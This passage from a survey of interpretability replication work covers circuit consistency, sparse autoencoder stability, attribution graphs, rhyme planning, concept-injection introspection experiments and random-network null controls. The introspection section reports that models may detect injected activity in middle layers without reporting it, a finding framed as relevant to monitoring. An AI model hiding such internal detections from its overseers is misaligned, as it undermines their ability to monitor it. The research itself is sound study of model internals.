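Wang and colleagues took a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium and found that a small set of heads again had most of the direct influence on the output. But some of these heads did not attend to the two names, which suggested a more complicated process.

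In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues made a much larger comparison using Pythia, a family of open models each released with 154 training checkpoints. They looked for circuits for four simple tasks, including the Mary and John sentences, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, a program searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

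Name movers appeared in models of every size after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, at or just before the point where the models learned the task. After that, individual heads sometimes lost their roles and others took over, occasionally late in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar in small and large models, though larger models used more components. However, the heads that suppress repeated words had a different effect in GPT-2 small, where they lower the score of the right answer, Mary, than in Pythia, where they lower the score of the wrong answer, John.

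This is good evidence that the circuit was not peculiar to GPT-2 small, but weaker evidence that the models work the same way in detail. Tigges and colleagues scored heads for types already known from earlier work, a method poorly suited to finding unfamiliar steps, and a circuit that preserves 80 per cent of performance leaves the rest unexplained. The shared algorithm is also very general: notice the repeated name, ignore it, and output the other. Two models may agree at that level because they both solve the problem, just as Claude could guess the published steps for a similar task.

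### Trott's five kinds of sameness

Different random seeds offer a cleaner comparison, since the architecture and training data stay fixed. Even then, researchers have to decide what counts as the same component, because the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

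| Axis | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both have components that do the same thing |
| Developmental | The components appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | They have similar geometry, for instance in the space of the model's parameters |

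On Trott's reading of the literature, claims about induction heads hold on the first four axes, if position means relative depth. The list is useful because a claim can hold on one axis and fail on another, and researchers who write that a circuit "generalises" often don't say which axis they mean.

Trott tested the scheme on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly every run, these heads appeared after about a thousand training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their positions varied much more than their timing, especially between sizes. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which does not show what they do for the model.

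### Sparse autoencoder features across seeds

Researchers can also test whether a finding repeats by retraining the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and leaving the language model unchanged. If an SAE's features are the model's own parts, a second SAE trained with a different seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They found differences between seeds in three language models. The differences were greater for TopK SAEs, a popular type that keeps a fixed number of features active, than for an older type.

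The percentage depends on what counts as the same feature. Most researchers compare the directions of two features and require a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also describes a stricter rule that requires a match in both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back into the activity.

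Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The 75 per cent average does not contradict the 30 per cent, because the model, the number of features and the matching rule were all different.

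The unstable features mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction or the language model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many because they were active less often. Their automatic labels also tended to describe spelling more than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their labels, compared with 11.3 per cent of the labels for stable features.

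Taken together, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region, or subspace, of the model's activity in every SAE, which suggests they were not just noise. Similarly, two mapmakers can describe the same flat surface with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east. Using artificial data with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that SAEs could recover such a subspace while failing to recover the individual features in it.

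Some overlap would occur by chance, since the region's effective dimension was about 60 per cent of that of the whole space. But chance would not explain why a classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on another. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list instability across seeds among the known failures of SAEs. A named feature from one SAE is therefore weak evidence about the model until someone finds it again with another seed. As a partial remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pool the features of several SAEs and build a new SAE from those that recur. Their pooled SAEs reconstructed the activity about as well as ordinary ones.

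### Why algorithms recur more often than components

The heads that perform a given function differ between seeds and sometimes change during a single training run, and many SAE features disappear when someone retrains the SAE. The steps of an algorithm, the timing of its development and the subspaces that features occupy are more stable. Training probably explains much of this, because it rewards a network for its output regardless of which heads produce it. For example, networks trained on a task that requires detecting a repeated name can use different heads to detect it.

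A claim about an algorithm is therefore more likely to hold in another model than a list of heads is. But it is also easier to confirm, because it is less specific. "The model ignores the repeated name" would remain true under almost any rearrangement of the network, including some in which the model fails on sentences that the researchers never tried. Researchers who want to intervene in a new model or monitor it need the particular components, and they have to find those again each time. Algorithms don't always carry over either, as the declining role of induction heads in larger models shows.

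### Venues for replications

Replication studies have had few obvious places to appear, since conferences tend to want new methods. In 2026 two venues asked for them. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a Reproducibility Challenge with submissions due at the end of July. It invited participants to compare a published method with stronger baselines, remove parts of it to see which ones matter, try it on other models and tasks, or evaluate it by other measures. The organisers welcomed negative results and described the focus as "not on questioning the validity of prior work, but on enriching it".

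NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, made the existing Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for its meeting in Sydney in December 2026. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the track accepts successful, partial and failed replications. A submission must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so it receives the same scrutiny as other work there. The paper being replicated must have appeared in a leading conference or journal in 2025 or later, which excludes the induction-head and indirect-object papers of 2022 and the articles that Anthropic publishes only on its own site.

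## Testing findings about closed models on open ones

Several of the most cited findings since 2024 concern Anthropic's closed Claude models, so outsiders can test those findings only on open models. The open models are usually much smaller, and someone else trained the available interpretability tools on a much smaller budget.

When a finding about a closed model also holds in an open one, the result is fairly easy to interpret, since it makes the original claim more believable. A failure to replicate is harder to interpret. Suppose Anthropic reports that Claude plans its rhymes, and a student finds no sign of planning in an open model with 2 billion parameters. The original claim may be false, planning may appear only in larger models, or the small model may plan in a way that the student's tools can't detect. For example, her transcoder might have 400,000 features, none of which represents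 the planned word, while Anthropic's has 30 million.

When a finding fails to replicate in an open model, further experiments can help to explain why. Repeating the test in models of several sizes shows whether the effect grows with scale. Trying the tool on a mechanism that is already understood shows how far to trust it, and a second tool with different weaknesses may detect what the first one missed. But models also differ in their training, so a failure may still be hard to interpret after these experiments, as with the mixed results of the Jacobian lens on Qwen.

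### Attribution graphs outside Anthropic

Anthropic's 2025 article "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" described ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku that used attribution graphs and interventions. That August, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report on attempts to use the method elsewhere, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. By then, three groups had built their own implementations of it. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme had written circuit-tracer, EleutherAI had written a separate library, Attribute, and Goodfire had built an internal version. Visitors to Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 graphs.

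According to the joint report, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs mostly made sense and showed expected and unexpected mechanisms, along with gaps and parts that nobody could interpret. This is mainly a result about the method. The open models had at most a few billion parameters, and the report describes their behaviours and mechanisms as often less "exciting" than Haiku's. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, lead authors on Anthropic's two papers about the method, helped write the report, so it was not an outside check.

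Lindsey and colleagues describe three limits that they found especially notable:

- Transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and use it to add, but attribution graphs for addition show something like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs.
- A graph describes one prompt. It can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.
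- Every graph contains error nodes, which stand for activity that the transcoder failed to capture. In many cases there are so many of these that nobody can trace the important part of the circuit.

Outside researchers also have to use methods that need fewer computing resources. Storing the activations from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, so most researchers train their transcoders on small batches of activations that they constantly refill.

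Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a mechanism that researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and two colleagues found in 2023 that certain neurons lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model, drew a graph for this prompt, and checked how the most influential features behaved for about a hundred other starting years.

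Many of the features did concern larger numbers. The feature that most influenced the answer 18 was active, in ordinary text, just before the later years in lists of dates. But on the test prompts it favoured years above 60 almost regardless of when the war began, so it would support 62 as the end even of a war that started in 1790. Another feature had an effect only when the starting year was 11. The feature ranked 14th of 137 favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones and, in ordinary text, was active before the second half of pairs such as "right or wrong".

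Goodfire regards this as a validation of the method, because the transcoder found relevant features without the laborious experiments of 2023. The result does show that the graph pointed to the right kind of computation, but someone who did not already know the simple rule might have struggled to recover it from these features. Both studies examined the same network, so scale cannot explain the differences between them. Goodfire suspects the differences arose because it chose features from one prompt, whereas Hanna's group had pooled many prompts, and because it used a measure of influence designed for ordinary neurons.

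The other check is to test the finding with a different tool. In one of Anthropic's best-known examples, researchers ask Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which lead to Austin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeats this example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's ordinary neurons instead of a transcoder.

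The researchers first estimated how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the five likeliest next tokens, and kept 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions were particularly meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activity by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. In a wider test on 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

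Arora and colleagues picked 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, with the published categories in mind, which makes the match look neater than it is. The interventions are better evidence because a wrong grouping could have failed the test, and one grouping did. The researchers also used a different model and no transcoder, so a quirk of Haiku or of Anthropic's transcoder cannot easily explain the agreement. The Dallas example is now one of the better supported findings from the Haiku article.

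### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyme planning, from the same article, has had a harder time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". It could do this by improvising, which means writing the line and choosing a rhyme only on reaching the last word. Or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads up to it. Anthropic reported evidence for planning, which Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, sets out before testing it:

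1. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.
2. The researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at each position in the prompt, and it changed the final word only at the line break.
3. On a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the feature for a different word made Haiku end its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

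This is strong evidence, because the effect of an intervention at the line break has to last through a whole line of writing. But Anthropic found planned-word features in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may have failed to capture them in the rest, or Haiku may not always plan.

Jacopin divided the finding into three claims and tested each on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He used six open transcoders, which gave him seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and ran everything on one consumer graphics card.

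| Claim | Result in the open models |
|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one position | Held in all seven combinations |
| That position is the line break before the new line | Not recovered: it was at or next to the end of the prompt |
| Features for the planned word are active at the line break | Not recovered |

The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, because steering a model towards a word just before it has to produce one should work even if the model never plans. In Jacopin's first experiment, the prompts stopped right before the rhyming word, and steering worked at the last token in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. Only two of the seven effects were large enough to change what the model wrote, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85 for the injected word. Randomly chosen features also tended to have their greatest effect at the last token,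 though that effect was much smaller. The position therefore mostly shows where any steering has the most direct route to the output.

Jacopin ran a second experiment closer to the original, because a model with only one word left to write has nothing to plan. He stopped the prompt at the line break before the fourth line of a poem, steered the model at that point, and let it write the whole line. He collected 8,640 lines under four conditions that included or left out different parts of the intervention.

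Steering had a strong effect on the start of the new line but little on the rhyme at its end. When Jacopin injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B, it became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none of the unsteered samples. One of these lines was "Around the town, she went about", which keeps the poem's original rhyme. The number of lines with the new rhyme rose only from 21 to 38 out of 720, and 15 of the 38 had "around" as both first and last word. In the other three combinations, steering produced at most four lines with the new rhyme. The experiment could have detected a change in as few as 1.3 to 6.1 per cent of lines, depending on the combination, so an effect as large as Haiku's 70 per cent would have been obvious.

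Jacopin's method could still have missed evidence of planning. He could not draw attribution graphs for these transcoders on his hardware, so he had searched for features whose output pointed towards words with a particular rhyme. This search finds features that make a model say a word, but it would miss features that represent a plan if their output doesn't point towards those words, which might be the case. The features he suppressed were also inactive at the position where steering worked, so he never removed an active plan, which Anthropic had done.

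He therefore tried activation patching, which needs no transcoder. He wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme in each poem. He then copied Gemma's activity at the line break, at every layer, from one poem into the other. If the line break held the plan, the fourth line of the second poem should now follow the first poem's rhyme. This happened in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The test would have detected an effect of 1.4 per cent.

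Gemma does not seem to store its rhyme at the line break alone. However, the original rhyming word was still in the prompt, so Gemma could have used it to override a plan patched in from the other poem. Gemma also produced the expected rhyme in only 28 per cent of unpatched lines, and Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems for Jacopin to include it.

### "Not recovered" and the question of scale

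Jacopin describes the second and third claims as "not recovered" rather than refuted. This is partly because Haiku is much larger than any model he tested, so his results may show only that small models do not plan. His first set of tools could also have missed a plan. The patching test makes this less likely for Gemma, but he did not run it on the other models. Improvisation is the simplest explanation of his results, but he points out that he inferred it from not finding evidence of planning. An earlier version of the paper, submitted to the BlackboxNLP reproducibility challenge, presented improvisation as a finding. The reviewers objected, and he agreed with them.

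His results also show that the size of the steering effect depended more on the transcoder than on the model, and it varied by more than six orders of magnitude. In one Qwen combination, swapping the injected feature for another from the same transcoder raised the injected word's probability from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times, though that was still only 0.009. A researcher who tried only one combination could have reported a dramatic success or almost no effect.

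Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen (2026) give some support to the explanation based on scale. According to Jacopin, they used cross-layer transcoders to find rhyme planning in Qwen3 models, and the signs of it grew stronger between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The weaker signs in their smallest models fit what Jacopin saw. However, the smaller of his own two Qwen models responded more to steering than the larger one, though both effects were too small to change any text and he could not test larger models.

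Ameisen worked on the original Haiku research, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. A larger model's transcoder may also be better or worse, which would look like an effect of scale. Nanda used the Jacobian lens on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and failed to find rhyme planning, so size alone may not be enough, or the lens may be poor at detecting plans. Jacopin suggests looking for the smallest model in which Anthropic's full result holds, including the features at the line break. Researchers could use patching for this on any open model that fits their hardware. For now, the finding that Haiku plans is well supported, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it directly. There is some evidence that larger open models do something similar.

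### Introspection by concept injection

The debate about introspection involves much larger open models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, asks whether a model can notice a change that researchers make to its own activity. The test has three steps:

1. Record the model's activity on a prompt about a concept, such as bread, and subtract its activity on neutral prompts. The difference is a direction for bread.
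2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. On some trials, add the direction to the model's activity at one layer. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Lindsey's strict measure requires the model to answer coherently, say that it detects something, name the right concept, and do so before its own text could reveal the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and other Claude models did worse.

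Naming the concept is less impressive than noticing the steering. Steering a model towards bread makes it talk about bread anyway, so once it has said "yes", it may well go on to mention bread. Lindsey makes this point himself and finds it more interesting that the model notices the steering. He suggests that the model may have a mechanism for detecting activity that is unusual for the context.

An independent researcher then tried the test on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models. The model never met all four conditions in 400 trials, and it never claimed to detect a thought in 80 trials without an injection. Llama wrote normally under weak steering but did not mention the concept, while under strong steering it named the concept but wrote nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that this kind of introspection comes from the way Anthropic trains its models after the initial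 stage, and is not a general property of large models.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) studied the same Llama model and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and obtained a partial replication. Their findings suggest a simpler reason for the null result.

| | Null result on Llama 405B | Lederman and Mahowald on Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2 | 821 |
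| Layers (of 126) | 84, then 70, 90 and 100 | Every tenth layer from 20 to 90 |
| Measure | All four conditions together | Detection and correct naming, counted separately |
| Detection | No strict successes | From 4.3% at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30 |
| Correct concept | No strict successes | From 0.7% at layer 80 to 12.9% at layer 30 |

The null result came from the later layers, where Lederman and Mahowald also found very little. At layer 80, only 0.7 per cent of coherent answers named the right concept, a rate that would give fewer than three in 400. A search at layer 30 might have had a different result. The researcher also used a compressed version of the model to save money, which could have disturbed its activity. The failure on Llama is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's training, and even weaker evidence against the finding on Claude.

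Lederman and Mahowald's positive results also call for some caution. Neither model claimed to detect a thought on trials without an injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Injections might also make a model more likely to say "yes" in general. They had little effect on answers to 20 ordinary questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, but more effect on answers to questions that resembled the test. With one setting that worked well for detection, Qwen answered "yes" 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it could feel its hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

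In the most worrying control, Lederman and Mahowald asked the steered model whether a different model had received an injection. The steered model could read the other model's conversation but had no evidence either way. At many layers, it said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, which suggests that it was not detecting anything at those layers. At a few layers, including layer 30 in Qwen, it said "yes" about itself clearly more often, and Lederman and Mahowald based their later experiments on these layers. They had interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of their paper.

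They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When Qwen claimed to detect a thought and named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21 per cent. They argue that a model with access to the content of an injection should make mistakes related to it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the grader, Claude 3 Haiku, was told to count any related concept as correct, so near misses could not appear among the wrong answers.

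Three other experiments give better support. In one, the researchers had the model say the concept word, such as "Bread", before the question. At every layer, this improved its naming of the concept more than its detection of the injection. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen named the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. In the third, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer, and right ones came later, at about 43 words for one layer. These results are what one would expect if Qwen first detected an anomaly and the steering then gradually pushed its text towards the concept.

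Some open models may detect injections without reporting them. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens to read the middle layers of models in trials where they answered "no". Those layers favoured "yes" far more than in trials without an injection, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but the late layers reversed this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, also argues that models have more of this ability than they show by default. It cites work in which light extra training let a model detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections and name 71.2 per cent of new concepts. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that such training may install a new ability.

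That paper accepts that models detect injections and examines whether this counts as introspection. A model might represent its own internal state, or it might only react to an irregularity and report it, much as a person can feel dizzy without knowing anything about the inner ear. Repeating Lindsey's test on more models will not settle this. The replications so far support the claim that large models sometimes detect interference with their activity. They give less support to the claim that a model can report what it is thinking about, which would matter most for monitoring it.

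### The coffee feature

Anthropic's 2024 article "Scaling Monosemanticity" reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and that people can use these features to steer it. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for comparable results in Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each layer, whereas Anthropic's largest SAE had 34 million features.

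The basic results held up in Llama. One feature in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active on sentences closer to the subject. Without steering, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but when the researchers turned the feature up, it completed the sentence with coffee. Turning the feature down removed coffee from an answer about Swedish breakfasts. More abstract features, such as one for regret and mourning, also behaved as their labels suggested.

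Other features did not. The failures were of several kinds:

- **Labels that were too generous.** A feature with the label "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". Turning it down made Llama avoid the word "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral and write "casket" instead. A "Morocco" feature also responded to "morsel" and "morals".
- **Labels that did not distinguish features.** Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee. The researchers chose words to suit each label, but the labels did not predict which feature would respond most. One, supposedly about drinks such as wine and coffee, ignored the word "coffee" by itself but responded to "cup of poison".
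- **Features that were nearly always on.** A feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.
- **Unexpected steering.** Turning up a tennis feature slightly changed Llama's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger push produced tennis. A pigeon feature made it name the American robin as an example of a bird.

Ronge and colleagues looked for examples of failure and do not say how common they are, so their paper doesn't show that most features are bad. Language models wrote the labels, and a consistent feature may have a wrong label. For example, "words that begin with coff" is a clear description of the coffin feature, though a less useful one. That feature also came from layer 29 of 32, close to the output, whereas Anthropic had studied a middle layer. But the Morocco feature came from layer 18, so depth cannot fully explain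 the failures.

A larger SAE might split some of Llama's muddled features into more specific ones. Anthropic found that a single San Francisco feature in a small SAE split into eleven in its largest. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Claude 3 Sonnet's features are cleaner than Llama's. Anthropic's researchers had written in related articles that some features may be hard to interpret and that automatic labels are only hypotheses.

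The tests on Llama therefore supported the claim that interpretable, steerable features exist, but undercut the hope that people can choose a feature by its label and rely on the effect. Ronge and colleagues argue that a method for controlling AI systems should not have failures this easy to find. This is a fair standard for safety work, though stricter than the one the original article claimed to meet.

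### What outsiders need from the original report

These attempts would have been easier to carry out and interpret if the original reports had given more detail. Some of the missing information is dull, but it can decide whether a replication succeeds:

- **The intervention.** Outsiders need the layers, the token positions and the strength, including the scale for measuring strength. Jacopin had to guess how hard Anthropic had steered, and the best value in his own tests ranged from 1 to 25. A steering strength of 5 in "Scaling Monosemanticity" also means something different from a coefficient of 5 in the Llama study.
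- **The results without the intervention.** Jacopin points out that the rhyme article gives no baseline probabilities and shows its results in interactive figures that do not print the numbers.
- **The search.** Anthropic found its planning features by tracing back from a completed line, and Jacopin's different search may have led him to a different conclusion. A report should say how the researchers found each feature and how many others they tried.
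- **The failures.** "About half of the poems" is a useful figure. There is no such figure for the proportion of misleading features in most SAE demonstrations.
- **The scoring.** Lederman and Mahowald published the full instructions for their grader, which is why readers can see that it counted near misses as correct.
- **The software.** An earlier version of Jacopin's code read Gemma's activity at the wrong point inside each layer and reported rhyme features as active. At the correct point their activity was exactly zero. In another case, updated software changed one of his main results from 0.777 to 0.687 with the same model.

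Even with a complete report, outsiders who failed to reproduce a finding on an open model could not tell whether the claim was false or the effect depended on scale. The developer could help by running the same experiment, with the same code, on an open model and publishing both results. If the experiment worked there, outsiders could check their own tools against that result. If it failed, they would already know that their own failure on that model was weak evidence about the closed one.

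## Controls with random networks and comparisons with simpler methods

A finding can appear in many models because the method produces it even where there is nothing to find. Researchers check for this with a null control, in which they run the same analysis on something that cannot contain what they are looking for. If the analysis still produces the finding, the original result was not evidence of a discovery. The best-known example comes from brain imaging.

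### The dead salmon

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They used fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. They tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the photographs and the rest periods, and counted a voxel as active if chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times. Sixteen voxels passed, and several formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

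With 8,064 tests at that threshold, about eight should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels also tend to vary together, so false positives can form clusters that look like a brain region. When the team applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at much looser thresholds. The full article by Bennett and colleagues, under the same title, found that only 60 to 75 per cent of the 2008 fMRI studies in five journals had used such a correction. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the study with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

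The dead salmon result shows that the uncorrected analysis was poor evidence that living people have brain regions for judging emotions, but not that they lack such regions. Readers could see that the evidence was poor without knowing what was wrong with the statistics.

Interpretability researchers usually use a network with random weights as a control, much as the fMRI study used a dead salmon. This control is less clean because a random network still transforms its input, so its activity depends on the words or pixels it receives. Much of the disagreement about these controls is over how much information a random network contains.

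### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind, the gradient, shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the answer. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero during this calculation, which gives cleaner pictures.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several saliency methods in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

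When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly did, even when all the weights were random. In the maps from two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original maps. An edge detector, a simple program that uses no network, produced similar pictures. The researchers concluded that the methods that failed could not help anyone debug a model.

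Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain the failures. If a picture contains a single handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the right thing to highlight, and a random network may highlight it too. They therefore designed tasks where the right map would differ from a random network's map. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso when the network was trained and both objects when it was random. This showed that the method did depend on the model, and on these tasks it passed as easily as the gradient.

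Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the randomisation test. They proved that under a common measure of similarity between maps, pure noise scores close to the best possible result, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change above them can make it affect the network's answer, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In a test that blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the network's answer, guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient.

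These objections do not overturn the principle that an explanation should depend on the model, which Yona and Greenfeld explicitly accept. But passing the randomization test is weak evidence if noise can also pass, and a method may fail because of the images used or the layers that were not randomized. The claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model holds only for some tasks.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

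Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either keeping or also replacing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. In another control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token.

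To score a feature, a language model first wrote an explanation of it from examples. The model then saw texts with certain tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Only the control with fresh random inputs scored near chance.

The features in random networks differed from those in trained ones. In a random network, one feature was active on the word "small" and another on "tasks". The language model described the "small" feature as "adjectives describing size, or nouns representing concepts or objects" described by their size, which makes the feature sound more abstract than it is. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded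 to many different words while still fitting their explanation. They found few, if any, such features in random networks, where the spread stayed low at every depth.

A random network can produce word features because the input already contains them. If a token's embedding x is a mixture of a few active features z, then x = Dz, where the matrix D gives each feature a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The same few features are active, but in new directions, and an SAE can find them there. Experiments with artificial data suggested that random networks may also make their activations sparser than the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

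Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still find learned computation in trained models. Their result counts against using the score as evidence of quality, as many SAE papers had done. However, Anthropic's 2023 dictionary-learning paper had found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in their smaller models. A study of networks trained on chess had also found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A high average score in a large language model is therefore weak evidence of learned computation, but a feature that responds to many different words for one idea is stronger evidence.

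### A test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose turning the random network into a routine statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and score each result in the same way. Then they calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

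If three out of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't have to take much compute.

They tried it on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

| What the probe reads | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
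|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, from BERT | Every layer far better | No layer significantly better, though later layers show a rising trend |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Better | Only the middle layers better, by a much smaller margin |
| Latitude and longitude of named places, from Pythia-160M | Far better, even from the embeddings alone | Better by the final layers |

The test measures what BERT's trained layers add to the information already in the input. The input contains the reviewer's words, and a probe can pick out "terrible" after it has passed through random layers. The results therefore do not mean that BERT has no information about sentiment. Failing to find a significant difference with a thousand sentences also does not prove there is none.

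For the place names, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and passing the embeddings through the random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. Because the embeddings contained geographic information from training, this control tests what the later layers contribute, not whether the model has learned where places are. Reports of such tests need to state which parts were random.

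From the start, the Othello-GPT researchers also ran their probes on an untrained network as a control. Jacopin's random features served a similar purpose in the rhyme study.

Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test "a low bar". Passing can rule out random computation as the source of a result, but several incompatible explanations may still pass. They also exempt exploratory work from the test, because it is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

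### Circuits that appear only after pruning

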